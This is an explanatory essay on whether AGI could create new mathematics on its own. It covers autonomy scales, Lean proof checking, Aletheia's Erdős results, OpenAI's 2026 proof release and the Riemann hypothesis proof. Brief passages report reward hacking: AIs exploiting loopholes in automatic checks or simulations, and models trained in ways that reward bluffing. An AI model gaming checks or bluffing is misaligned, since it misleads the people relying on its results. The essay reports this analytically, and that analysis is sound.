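# Whether AGI could create new mathematics on its own and transform science and business

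## What the claim says and the steps it depends on

Mathematics is the study of what follows from stated assumptions. A theorem is a statement that someone has proved from such assumptions, and a conjecture is one that mathematicians propose or believe but have not proved. Scientists and businesses often use mathematical results, for example to forecast epidemics or route delivery vans. Until 2025, people proved almost all theorems. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove many of them, and in November 2026 they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

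Results like that have drawn attention to a much bigger claim. In its strongest form, the claim is that a general-purpose AI will do mathematics with no human direction, choosing the questions, inventing the concepts they call for and proving the answers. Because careful reasoning is much the same skill everywhere, the claim goes, the same AI will also write and test equations for cells, materials and markets. Laboratories and firms will apply the results, and discovery will move at the speed of computers.

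Few people defend the whole claim. The researchers who build the systems tend to assert one part of it, and they differ on which part.

### Who makes the claim

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads science research at the AI company Google DeepMind, defends the step from tools to discoveries. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) says his team starts by asking, "Which foundational scientific bottlenecks, if solved, would unlock cascades of transformative, downstream discovery?" (A bottleneck is the slow step that sets the pace of a whole process.) He calls these "root node" problems, and he wants only those that scientists expect to resist traditional methods for another decade. He predicts that within five years AI will have enabled "dozens, if not more, Nobel Prize ...".

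That is a large benefit with rather little autonomy. Kohli describes today's systems as tools that scientists use, and he reports that people must now specify problems with great care because an AI agent tends to find a solution that breaks some unwritten assumption. His best example, AlphaFold, also fits the mathematical version of the claim poorly, because it proved no theorems. It learned from decades of laboratory measurements to predict a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids.

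OpenAI researchers treat mathematics as a route to general intelligence. Sébastien Bubeck explained why in OpenAI's April 2026 podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* One wrong step ruins a long proof, so a model that produces long correct proofs must be able to catch and fix its own mistakes. He said OpenAI hopes that "this property that they acquire through mathematics will generalize", which is also why schools teach people mathematics. He also expects models to do "more or less everything that human researchers do" within a year or two.

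His colleagues say similar things. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alex Wei called mathematics "a very good proving ground for AI" because people can agree on whether a proof is correct. Sheryl Hsu said in the same article that the aim was general intelligence, not papers or medals. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded conversation with the mathematician Terence Tao, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained the company's motive by saying "we care about generalization". Chen wanted the same depth of reasoning in biology, where it is much less clear what counts as a breakthrough.

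These statements mix two arguments. One is that training on mathematics makes a model better at other things. The other, which Bubeck also makes, is that OpenAI's training methods are general and progress is just easiest to see in mathematics. If the second is right, a famous proof is a sign of broader progress but not the cause of it. To support the first argument, researchers would have to train models with and without the mathematics and compare them on other work. To support the second, they would only need evidence that models are improving in other fields too.

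### Three meanings of "new mathematics"

A standard description of epidemics shows how much the phrase can cover. In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the work behind what epidemiologists call the SIR equations. They divide a population into the fraction still susceptible to a disease (S), the fraction infected (I) and the fraction recovered (R), and give the rate at which each one changes:

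- dS/dt = −βSI
- dI/dt = βSI − γI
- dR/dt = γI

The number β is how many people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day.

The equations are a **mathematical model**, a set of equations or rules that represents some part of the world. A model can be wrong. This one assumes that everyone mixes evenly and that nobody catches the disease twice. Those assumptions are a fair approximation for some diseases and a bad one for others, and only observation can show which diseases they fit.

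One **theorem** about the model follows directly from its second equation, which can be written as dI/dt = I(βS − γ). I is positive during an outbreak, so infections rise exactly when βS is larger than γ, or when (β/γ)S is larger than 1. β/γ is the number of people a typical case infects when everyone is susceptible, and multiplying by S corrects for those who no longer are. So an outbreak grows only when a typical case infects more than one other person. If a real outbreak broke this rule, it would show that the model didn't describe that outbreak accurately, but the theorem would still be true of the model.

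The third thing is a **method**. No simple formula gives the three fractions for every future date, so epidemiologists compute them in small steps with a program called a numerical solver. If β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, with 1% of people infected and 99% susceptible, then in one day 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.495% of the population, fall ill and 0.25% recover, which leaves 1.245% infected. The solver then repeats the calculation for each following day. A better method gets closer to the true curve or needs less computing.

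An AI could contribute a theorem, a model or a method. A theorem is judged by its proof, a model by how well it fits data, and a method by its accuracy and speed. The celebrated results of 2026 are mostly theorems, but the claim about transforming science depends mostly on models. For example, a health ministry facing a new virus would need data to estimate its β, and another theorem would not provide that.

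### AGI and autonomy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work in any field about as well as skilled people. OpenAI sets a higher bar in its mission statement, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition already includes autonomy and economic value, the claim that AGI could do mathematics on its own and transform business is nearly true by definition, and the dispute is then about whether anyone can build such a system.

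Autonomy is distinct from ability. It is how much of the work the AI does without a person, and that work includes four jobs: picking the problem, guiding the work, checking the result and deciding what the result is for. Three cases show how an AI can do some of these jobs while people do the others.

In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then a professor at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on the 42-year-old question of whether a well-known optimisation algorithm always settles on an answer. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, in Quanta Magazine, describes how he threw out the model's errors, kept the correct fragments and fed them back in. He proved a simplified case after about 12 hours and the full result some days later. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that drafts, checks and revises proofs, needed much less help. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026)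 reports that it calculated a family of constants called eigenweights with no human intervention once mathematicians had posed the question. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from one prompt to one agent. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checkable proof.

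| Job | Ryu and ChatGPT | Aletheia's eigenweights | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the problem | Ryu | Mathematicians | OpenAI's staff |
| Guides the work | Ryu, step by step | The AI | The AI, mostly from one prompt |
| Checks the result | Ryu | The AI, then mathematicians | A computer, for 42% of results |
| Decides what it is for | Ryu | Mathematicians | Whoever reads the papers |

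The machine's share has grown quickly in the middle two rows and hardly at all in the outer two. Frank (2026) emphasises this in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, pointing out that people gave the AIs both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) is enthusiastic overall but acknowledges that researchers still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, is more impressed by the same division of labour, because setting a goal, prompting and supervising can now be nearly all that is left for the scientist. There are signs that the machine's share is growing in the top row too. Bubeck says that OpenAI's models now ask questions good enough for mathematicians to consider writing papers about them. He would keep the bottom row for people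 because, in his view, an AI has no stake in curing a disease.

Published scales mostly combine the four jobs into a single ranking. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses six levels. At level 3 the AI runs and interprets experiments to answer a question people have set, and at level 5 it finds important problems and creates new concepts on its own. The strongest form of the claim requires level 5. King expects AI scientists to "transform the world", but he finds no existing system with the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. He also insists on reporting autonomy separately from the importance of the work, since a level 3 system may make a more important discovery than a level 5 system. Feng and colleagues also separate the two in mathematics, rating the eigenweights result "essentially autonomous" but placing it two levels below a landmark breakthrough.

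### Formal proofs, reinforcement learning and verifiable rewards

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. An ordinary proof is written for experts and skips what they can fill in, and checking a long one can take them years. In Lean, the author states the assumptions and the conclusion as code. For the epidemic rule, the assumptions would be that I is positive and that βS exceeds γ, and the conclusion would be that βSI − γI is positive. The checker rejects the proof unless every later line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule of logic. But the computer cannot confirm that the code expresses what the mathematician meant. A similar mismatch appeared in December 2025, when Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, which writes its proofs in ordinary language, on 700 open problems. Experts were able to grade 200 of the answers. Feng and colleagues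 count 63 as technically correct, but only 13 answered the question as its author had intended it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The cycle then repeats, often on harder problems. AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system, worked this way. Kohli explains that his team first had a language model translate ordinary problems into Lean to build a large library. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, and every proof that passed the check strengthened the model for the next round. After training on millions of problems, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

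A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from an automatic check, such as a correct final answer or a proof that compiles. The check can be repeated with little effort and does not depend on anyone's taste, which largely explains why AI improved so fast at mathematics. Most work has no such check. Hsu told Scientific American that the tasks that matter for AGI will be loosely specified and hard to mark right or wrong. A weak check can also train an AI to exploit the check's loopholes instead of doing the task well. Tao gives the example of an AI trained to match a computer simulation of the weather, which may learn to exploit quirks of the simulation that real weather does not share. The same could happen to an AI rewarded for agreeing with an SIR solver.

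### Skill transfer and uptake

Mathematical progress could reach the rest of the world by two routes. The first is skill transfer, in which training an AI on one kind of task makes it better at another. Researchers can measure this by testing the AI before and after the training. The second is uptake, in which people adopt a mathematical result or model and use it for something else. Its speed depends on how quickly people in laboratories and offices learn, come to trust new things and buy them.

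Transfer of skill between fields and uptake by scientists can each occur without the other. AlphaFold has one specialised skill, yet by Kohli's count more than three million scientists have used its database. A model might also become skilled at biology through training on proofs without any laboratory using it.

People often defend a claim about one with evidence for the other. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported OpenAI's new results in fields such as coding theory and combinatorics, and said they matter because AI's growing mathematical ability could accelerate discoveries in medicine and engineering. The proofs alone don't establish that engineers will use the theorems, or that the model that proved them will also be good at engineering. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more careful. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, and expects uses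 to come if and when mathematicians understand the ideas in them. That is an argument about uptake, with human understanding as the slow step. He notes that people could instead leave AI to understand and apply the results too, which would require skill transfer.

### The chain of steps

Laid end to end, the claim has seven steps. The epidemic example gives each one something concrete to do.

| Step | In the epidemic example | What a sceptic doubts |
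|---|---|---|
| Proofs | The AI proves the rule about when an outbreak grows. | The successes are a minority of many attempts, on questions that people had already framed. |
| Concepts | It thinks of counting how many others each case infects. | No automatic check can tell a fruitful definition from a useless one, so training has little to reward. |
| Skill transfer | Practice on proofs makes it better at interpreting patchy hospital data. | Practice on problems with clear answers may help only with other problems that have clear answers. |
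| Models of nature | It writes equations for a new virus to which immunity fades. | Many sets of equations fit the same data, and mathematics alone cannot pick the true one. |
| Tests | Epidemiologists compare its forecasts with later case counts. | Experiments and trials take as long as cells and patients take, however fast the theorist is. |
| Practical use | A ministry works out what share of people to vaccinate. | Someone has to understand, trust and pay for a result before it changes any decision. |
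| Economic effect | Fewer people fall ill and miss work. | Cheaper mathematics adds little to output where something else is the bottleneck. |

If every step had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 21% of the time. That figure is too low for the practical half of the claim, because some of the benefits do not need every step. AlphaFold went from data to a working model to mass use without a theorem or a new mathematical concept. But AlphaFold does not support the mathematical half, the idea that an AI's own theorems will set off the other changes.

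## How AI systems find and check new proofs

An AI model can write a wrong proof as fluently as a right one, so a system for research mathematics has to both produce arguments and reject the bad ones.

### Drafting, checking and revising

Anyone with a subscription to an AI model can start looking for a new proof. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) gives a half-joking recipe in which the user picks an open problem that a respected mathematician cared enough to write down, pastes it into a model such as Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, adds a few words of encouragement and waits an hour or two.

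Google DeepMind describes its system Aletheia as having three parts, all built on the same language model. A generator drafts a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier checks the draft for errors, and a reviser tries to fix the errors found. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a draft. If the attempts reach a preset limit first, Aletheia reports that it has no solution.

Feng and colleagues found that a model can often catch mistakes in its own draft if the checking step is separate from the reasoning that produced the draft. They guess that separation helps because training may reward a model for bluffing when it has no answer, or because a long train of thought may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

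Aletheia also searches the web, because a model working from memory invents references. One model without search, when asked about a knot, based its proof on a theorem from a paper that does not exist. Training the model to use search mostly stopped this, but subtler errors remained. In one answer, it attributed a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper that contains no such result. Such errors take longer to catch because someone has to read the paper.

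Aletheia scored 95% on 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and a little over 82% of those answers were correct. It sometimes returned no answer, which helped the mathematicians who worked with it because every wrong proof takes up an expert's time.

The more flawed drafts a verifier checks, though, the more likely it is to approve at least one. If it wrongly approves 5% of flawed drafts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of ten flawed drafts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Revision can make this worse, because a reviser that fixes the errors the verifier flags will leave in place those the verifier misses.

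### Aletheia's record on open problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind tried Aletheia on 700 open problems from a public list of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia returned no answer for 488 of them and gave 212 answers that its verifier had approved. Human graders could settle 200 of those answers and found 137 fundamentally flawed, so about two-thirds of these approvals were wrong.

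Another 50 answers were valid proofs, but they answered a question other than the one Erdős meant. Aletheia tended to answer the easiest reading of an ambiguous question, even if no expert would have read it that way. The remaining 13 answers addressed the questions Erdős meant, but nine of those questions already had solutions in the literature. The other four answers were new in whole or in part, which is 0.6% of the problems attempted.

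Feng and colleagues think none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and they conclude that many Erdős problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult. One problem that Aletheia solved was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

Aletheia's cycle of checking and revising helped, but most of the ability was already in the underlying language model. The same team gave the 13 problems to Deep Think, an agent that uses the same model without the cycle. Deep Think solved eight of them, using about twice as much computing as Aletheia. It also failed to calculate the eigenweights, the constants that Aletheia calculated without human help.

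These figures describe an old system, and by February 2026 Google DeepMind already had a much stronger base model than the one it used on the Erdős problems. The proportions still matter because they show what happens when a fallible reader checks many machine-written proofs.

### What a computer check guarantees

A program checks a formal proof instead of a fallible human reader, so a model can submit a thousand wrong proofs without raising the chance that one will pass. Bugs in the checker are possible but rare, and people can run a second, independently written checker on the same proof.

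AI systems can find a proof outside Lean and then translate it into Lean. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to the company, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then translated the results into Lean. Mathematicians call this last step autoformalization, and Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported in November that it was changing their field.

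Quartz (2026) noted that the August proofs had a "sorry" count of zero. In Lean, "sorry" is a placeholder for a skipped step, so a count of zero means no steps are marked as skipped. A reader should also have Lean list the axioms a proof relies on, because an author could add a missing step as an axiom.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive", the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept that one-line refutation, and a careless reader might think a computer had disproved the theorem.

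Lean's conventions cause similar trouble. In its natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 5 equals 0. Division by zero also gives 0, because Lean requires every function to return a value for every input. An expert writing on paper wouldn't account for either convention, so a conjecture copied carelessly into Lean can become trivially true or false.

Training an AI to get proofs past the checker rewards it for finding such slips. Other automatic checks have the same problem. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, removed two of them because the programs meant to verify the answers were faulty.

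Formal verification is worth the effort because a formal statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Experts who would need months to read the proof can read the statement in an afternoon, though they also need to check the definitions it uses. If those definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, many people have already examined them.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

The October release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. Most of the counts below come from Leech and colleagues, and the approximate ones are calculated from their percentages.

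| Outcome | Problems | Share of those posed |
|---|---|---|
| Posed to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Included in the release | 372 | 9% |
| Fully solved, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 6% |
| Solved in special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof supplied | about 156 | 4% |

Only 78 of the 372 results in the release, or 21%, are counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general claim. For instance, Borsuk's conjecture is that any bounded shape in n dimensions can be cut into n + 1 pieces that are each smaller across than the whole, and one of the papers gives a shape in nine dimensions that can't be cut this way. AI can't have produced the other 79% by trying huge numbers of candidates until one broke a conjecture, which is how people sometimes suspect it succeeds.

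OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and by 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider that normal for mathematics at this level. Seventeen faults among 722 papers is a small number, but four days is far too short for experts to read thousands of pages. More than half of the results had no complete Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

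The formal proofs needed human attention as well. Nobody had yet confirmed that their statements matched the original problems when Leech and colleagues wrote.

Some of the papers also depend on one another. One 62-page paper is about whether any algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, an extension of a problem posed by David Hilbert. It relies on two other new results from the same release, which no one had confirmed. If either result were wrong, the argument would fail, even if a referee had read the 62 pages carefully.

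### Reading the success rate

The 9% measures how often the model produced something that OpenAI thought worth releasing, not the chance that a released proof is correct. A low rate does little harm if the checking is good, because failed attempts waste only computing time. With poor checking, even a high rate would leave experts to sort through many plausible errors, as Aletheia's 137 flawed answers would have done if Google DeepMind had published them.

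The rate also doesn't show that AI is worse than people at research. These were open problems, so nobody had solved them before, and almost any mathematician would be delighted to solve one in eleven. A fair comparison would require giving mathematicians the same 4,000 questions and a similar amount of time.

The rate also depends on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had reported 45% in an earlier announcement. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse, so the difference probably reflects the choice of problems. October's 6% also isn't directly comparable with Aletheia's 0.6% from ten months earlier, because the October list seems to have been much harder. If so, AI improved more than tenfold over that period.

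The 9% success rate shows that nobody can yet give an AI system a particular problem and count on getting an answer. This is a serious limitation for an engineer who needs one specific theorem, but it hardly matters to a company that wants as many theorems as possible. If the engineer's theorem were as hard as the problems on OpenAI's list, the chance of getting a proof would be about one in eleven.

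According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. The average excludes more than 3,600 problems that the model worked on without producing a result. If each of those cost as much as a success, the total cost per result would be about $1,100 to $11,000.

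The programmer Simon Willison (2026) raised the same issue about the August results. OpenAI had said that finding them cost roughly $2,000, which he took to mean $2,000 each, and he noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. OpenAI answered much of that question in October when it gave the number of attempts. Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of employing a mathematician for a year.

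### Counting the famous problems

A success rate based on OpenAI's own list can't show how much of mathematics has changed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and then checks which have been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026. This is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

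Mathematicians used to settle fewer than one of these problems a year, and the recent pace is equivalent to 64 a year. That pace may not last, because the list is finite and the problems most open to AI's methods would naturally be settled first.

djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the previous decade. The first figure is very close to the 21% in OpenAI's release.

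Ranking problems by mentions favours old ones with memorable names, and it counts a passing remark in an introduction as much as a serious attempt. Leech and colleagues used a different ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), when they reported that the October release claimed progress on 90 of the "top 500" open problems. For this ranking, language models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, compare problems two at a time, and a statistical model combines the results. ProofAtlas says the ranking is not an expert consensus. djbinder's method is cruder, but it does not use any AI company's model to decide which problems are important.

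Neither count measures autonomy. djbinder includes both problems solved by AI and problems solved by people with heavy AI assistance, and the most famous entry on the list is in the second group.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s where the sum has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians proved that these real parts lie between 0 and 1, but within that strip they could exclude only a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges.

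The positions of the zeros limit how far the primes can deviate from their expected spacing. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, this excludes an eighth of the strip on each side. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

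The October result was out of date within seven weeks. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ primes below 10¹⁶. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result allowed the standard estimate of that number to be wrong by as much as 10¹⁴, and the full hypothesis reduces the maximum error to 10⁸.

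Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. Computers checked it, and Lean's community certified the proof the next day, as it reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the first release. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks, along with a proof of the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

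The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to check against its intended meaning. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians defined the zeta function in Mathlib and formally stated the hypothesis, well before any AI had offered a proof. The statement says, in effect, that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Any number theorist can compare that with Riemann's version. Most of the problems in the October release had no existing formal statement, so someone had to write one in addition to the model proving the theorem.

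A second famous problem, the invariant subspace problem, was solved on 2 December with a very different proof. It concerns linear operators, which generalise the matrices of school algebra. If complex numbers are allowed, every square matrix larger than 1 × 1 keeps the vectors of some smaller space within that space, though it may stretch or turn them. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the same is true of every bounded operator on the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that Anthropic had posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator for which this is false. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer checkers.

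### How much a person's guidance adds

Feng and colleagues sort results into three levels of autonomy. At level H the work is primarily human, at level C people and AI both contribute something essential, and at level A the AI produces all the core mathematics. The first three rows below are their own results, which they rated themselves. The other rows are later cases, rated using their definitions.

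| Result | What people did | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights | Posed the question and wrote the paper | A |
| Inequality about interacting particles | Turned Aletheia's outline into a full proof | C |
| Paper on "arithmetic volumes" | Had a proof already, but preferred the AI's | H |
| Most of the October release | Posed the problem in one prompt | A, if OpenAI's description is accurate |
| Riemann hypothesis | Guided the approach until near the end | C |
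| Invariant subspace problem | Confirmed the argument | Probably A |

The third row shows a limitation of the scale. An AI model found the right answer by itself, and the authors preferred its argument to their own and used it instead. The paper still counts as primarily human because the AI's part was small and the authors could have managed without it. In the second row, Aletheia suggested the strategy and two mathematicians, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, worked out the details, whereas people usually choose the strategy and leave the details to the AI.

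The high rating for the October results depends on OpenAI's statement that most of them came from a single prompt. Outsiders can examine that for only ten results, the ones for which OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts. A single prompt might be one sentence stating the problem, or it might include the full text of the most relevant paper, as Anderson advises. OpenAI also says that the proof about zeros above 7/8, perhaps the most striking result in the release, did not come from its standard procedure.

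The Riemann proof ranks lower on the scale even though it is far more important. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A fair test of his contribution would be to run the same model on the hypothesis many times without him and see how often it succeeded.

A little guidance might matter a lot because it reduces the number of routes a model has to search. If a proof requires ten choices of technique, with four options for each, there are 4¹⁰ possible routes, or about a million. If a mathematician settles three of the choices correctly, 4⁷ routes remain, or 16,384, which is 64 times fewer. Real models don't search blindly, so the true reduction is smaller, but good advice at the start of a long proof can still make an otherwise infeasible search feasible.

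The choice of problem can itself act as a hint, as the First Proof challenge suggests. In February 2026, eleven leading mathematicians published ten research questions from their own unpublished work and gave AI a week to answer them. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) credited an internal OpenAI model with solving five. The model could not have looked up the answers, because they were unpublished. But the mathematicians already had a proof for each question, so anyone attempting one knew that it could be solved with existing techniques. Nobody has that assurance with an open problem, where the conjecture may be false.

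OpenAI's model scored 50% on First Proof in February, and a later, presumably stronger one scored 9% on open problems in October. Part of that difference must be because people had already shown that the First Proof questions were within reach. Ten questions are too few to tell how large a part, since five successes out of ten would be unsurprising for a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 80%. The February score is also less certain than a Lean-checked result. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

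The people involved can't always say who contributed what. Epoch AI declined to count one joint result as solved by AI after an author told it that it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and machine reasoning. The Clay Mathematics Institute now has a similar problem with the $1 million it offers for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news digest, reports that the institute has not decided who should receive the money, because the prize rules predate AI that could prove theorems.

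## Whether AI can invent new concepts and theories

Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but Bernhard Riemann had posed it, and other mathematicians had spent 167 years building the theory around it. The strongest form of the claim that AGI could create new mathematics on its own requires an AI that could also pose such problems and build the theory around them.

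### Why a definition is harder to judge than a proof

A stated problem comes with a test of success, because a proposed proof is either correct or not, but a definition can't be wrong in the same way. Anyone may call a number "sevenish" if its digits add up to seven. Prime numbers are a better concept because they are more useful. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and a great many other proofs rely on this. Mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime because that would make the definition less useful, since 6 would then be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3.

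In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) ranks a result called Theorem 0.5 as the second best of his career, although it was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that "something like Theorem 0.5" should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He found them by slightly loosening the axioms of Garside theory, a branch of algebra that grew out of the study of braids. One of the definitions later became the key to his proof of a well-known conjecture, and that proof did far more for his reputation than Theorem 0.5 did.

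The epidemic model is similar. Deriving the rule for when an outbreak grows takes one line of algebra once someone has divided people into susceptible, infected and recovered. An AI that could only prove theorems would need someone like Kermack or McKendrick to choose those categories first.

### Mathematics as a network of proofs

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) try to make such judgements measurable. They picture mathematics as a hypergraph, a network in which a link can start from several points. Each point is a statement that follows from a fixed set of axioms, and each link leads from one or more statements to another that follows from them by a single rule of logic. For example, one link leads from "A" and "A implies B" to "B". The axioms are at the bottom, and a proof is the part of the network that connects them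 to a theorem.

Nearly every statement in this network is worthless. If a program starts with ten true statements and joins them in pairs with the word "and", it gets about 100 new ones. Joining those in pairs gives about 10,000, and after four rounds the program has about 10¹⁶ true but uninteresting statements. Human mathematics is a tiny part of the network, and an AI exploring at random would almost never reach it.

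Definitions help because they pack a large piece of the network into a single point, which later proofs can use in one step. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib had about 600 lines in October 2025 and would grow to 10¹⁰⁴ if written out in Lean's most basic terms. Shorter proofs are also much easier to find. If every step offers two plausible choices, a 40-step proof has about a trillion possible routes, and a definition that cuts it to 20 steps leaves about a million. So an AI that proves harder and harder theorems may eventually need new definitions even if nobody asks for them. It can't keep every new definition, though, because each one adds to the choices at every step.

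This suggests scoring a concept by how much it shortens existing mathematics. Suppose the same 50-line argument appears in 20 proofs, taking up 1,000 lines in total. If mathematicians name the argument, they can write it out once and refer to it in one line per proof, which takes 50 + 20 = 70 lines and saves 930. If the argument appears in only one proof, naming it adds one line.

For theorems, Barkeshli and colleagues suggest the ratio E = m/l, where m is the total length of the statements in the shortest proof and l is the length of the theorem's own statement. Fermat's Last Theorem scores highly because it fits on one line and its known proofs are very long. But a fact about a remote digit of π might also be short to state and long to prove, and hardly anyone would care about it. No program can find the shortest proof of every theorem, so in practice E has to be an estimate. Barkeshli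 and colleagues present E as a starting point and say that how to reward an AI for creating good abstractions is still an open research problem.

### Ten criteria for automated discovery

The same paper lists what an AI would have to do to count as an autonomous discoverer:

1. It works in a language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
2. It produces proofs that others can verify.
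3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from what it already knows.
4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
5. It proposes new definitions.
6. It picks out a small number of its proposals as discoveries.
7. It gives reasons for its choice, such as how much a theorem shortens other proofs.
8. It produces a research programme as well as individual proofs.
9. Independent tests, including human judgement, support its choices.
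10. When it runs in a loop and learns from its own discoveries, it keeps making new ones without limit.

"New" here means new to the AI. A program that knew only the axioms of arithmetic and came up with prime numbers would meet the fifth criterion, even though people have known about primes for more than two thousand years.

Barkeshli and colleagues had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini grade five existing systems against a list of criteria. None of the three gave any system full marks for producing a research programme. Only Fermat, a system that explores elementary arithmetic, got full marks from all three for proposing definitions. These results are weak evidence because the three models' grades often differed. For example, Gemini gave Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures, credit for proposing new definitions, but Claude and ChatGPT did not.

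In April 2026 the paper said there was no generally accepted case, outside narrow searches, of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own. OpenAI's models have since produced hundreds of proofs, which easily meet the criterion about verifiable proofs. They are much weaker evidence that AI can create definitions or research programmes, because people chose the problems.

### Programs that write their own conjectures

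Researchers have worked on programs that invent concepts for fifty years. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described a program called AM that started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and rules of thumb for combining them. It used rules Lenat had written to score how interesting each new concept was, and spent more time on the concepts with high scores. AM arrived at the counting numbers, primes and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but after that its ideas became dull. Lenat later concluded that AM had worked partly because small changes to short programs in Lisp, the language he used, often make mathematical sense.

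Later systems replaced some of the handwritten rules with learned ones. One called Minimo trains its conjecture generator to produce statements that its own prover can barely prove. This avoids statements that are trivial or far too hard for the prover, but difficult statements aren't necessarily interesting.

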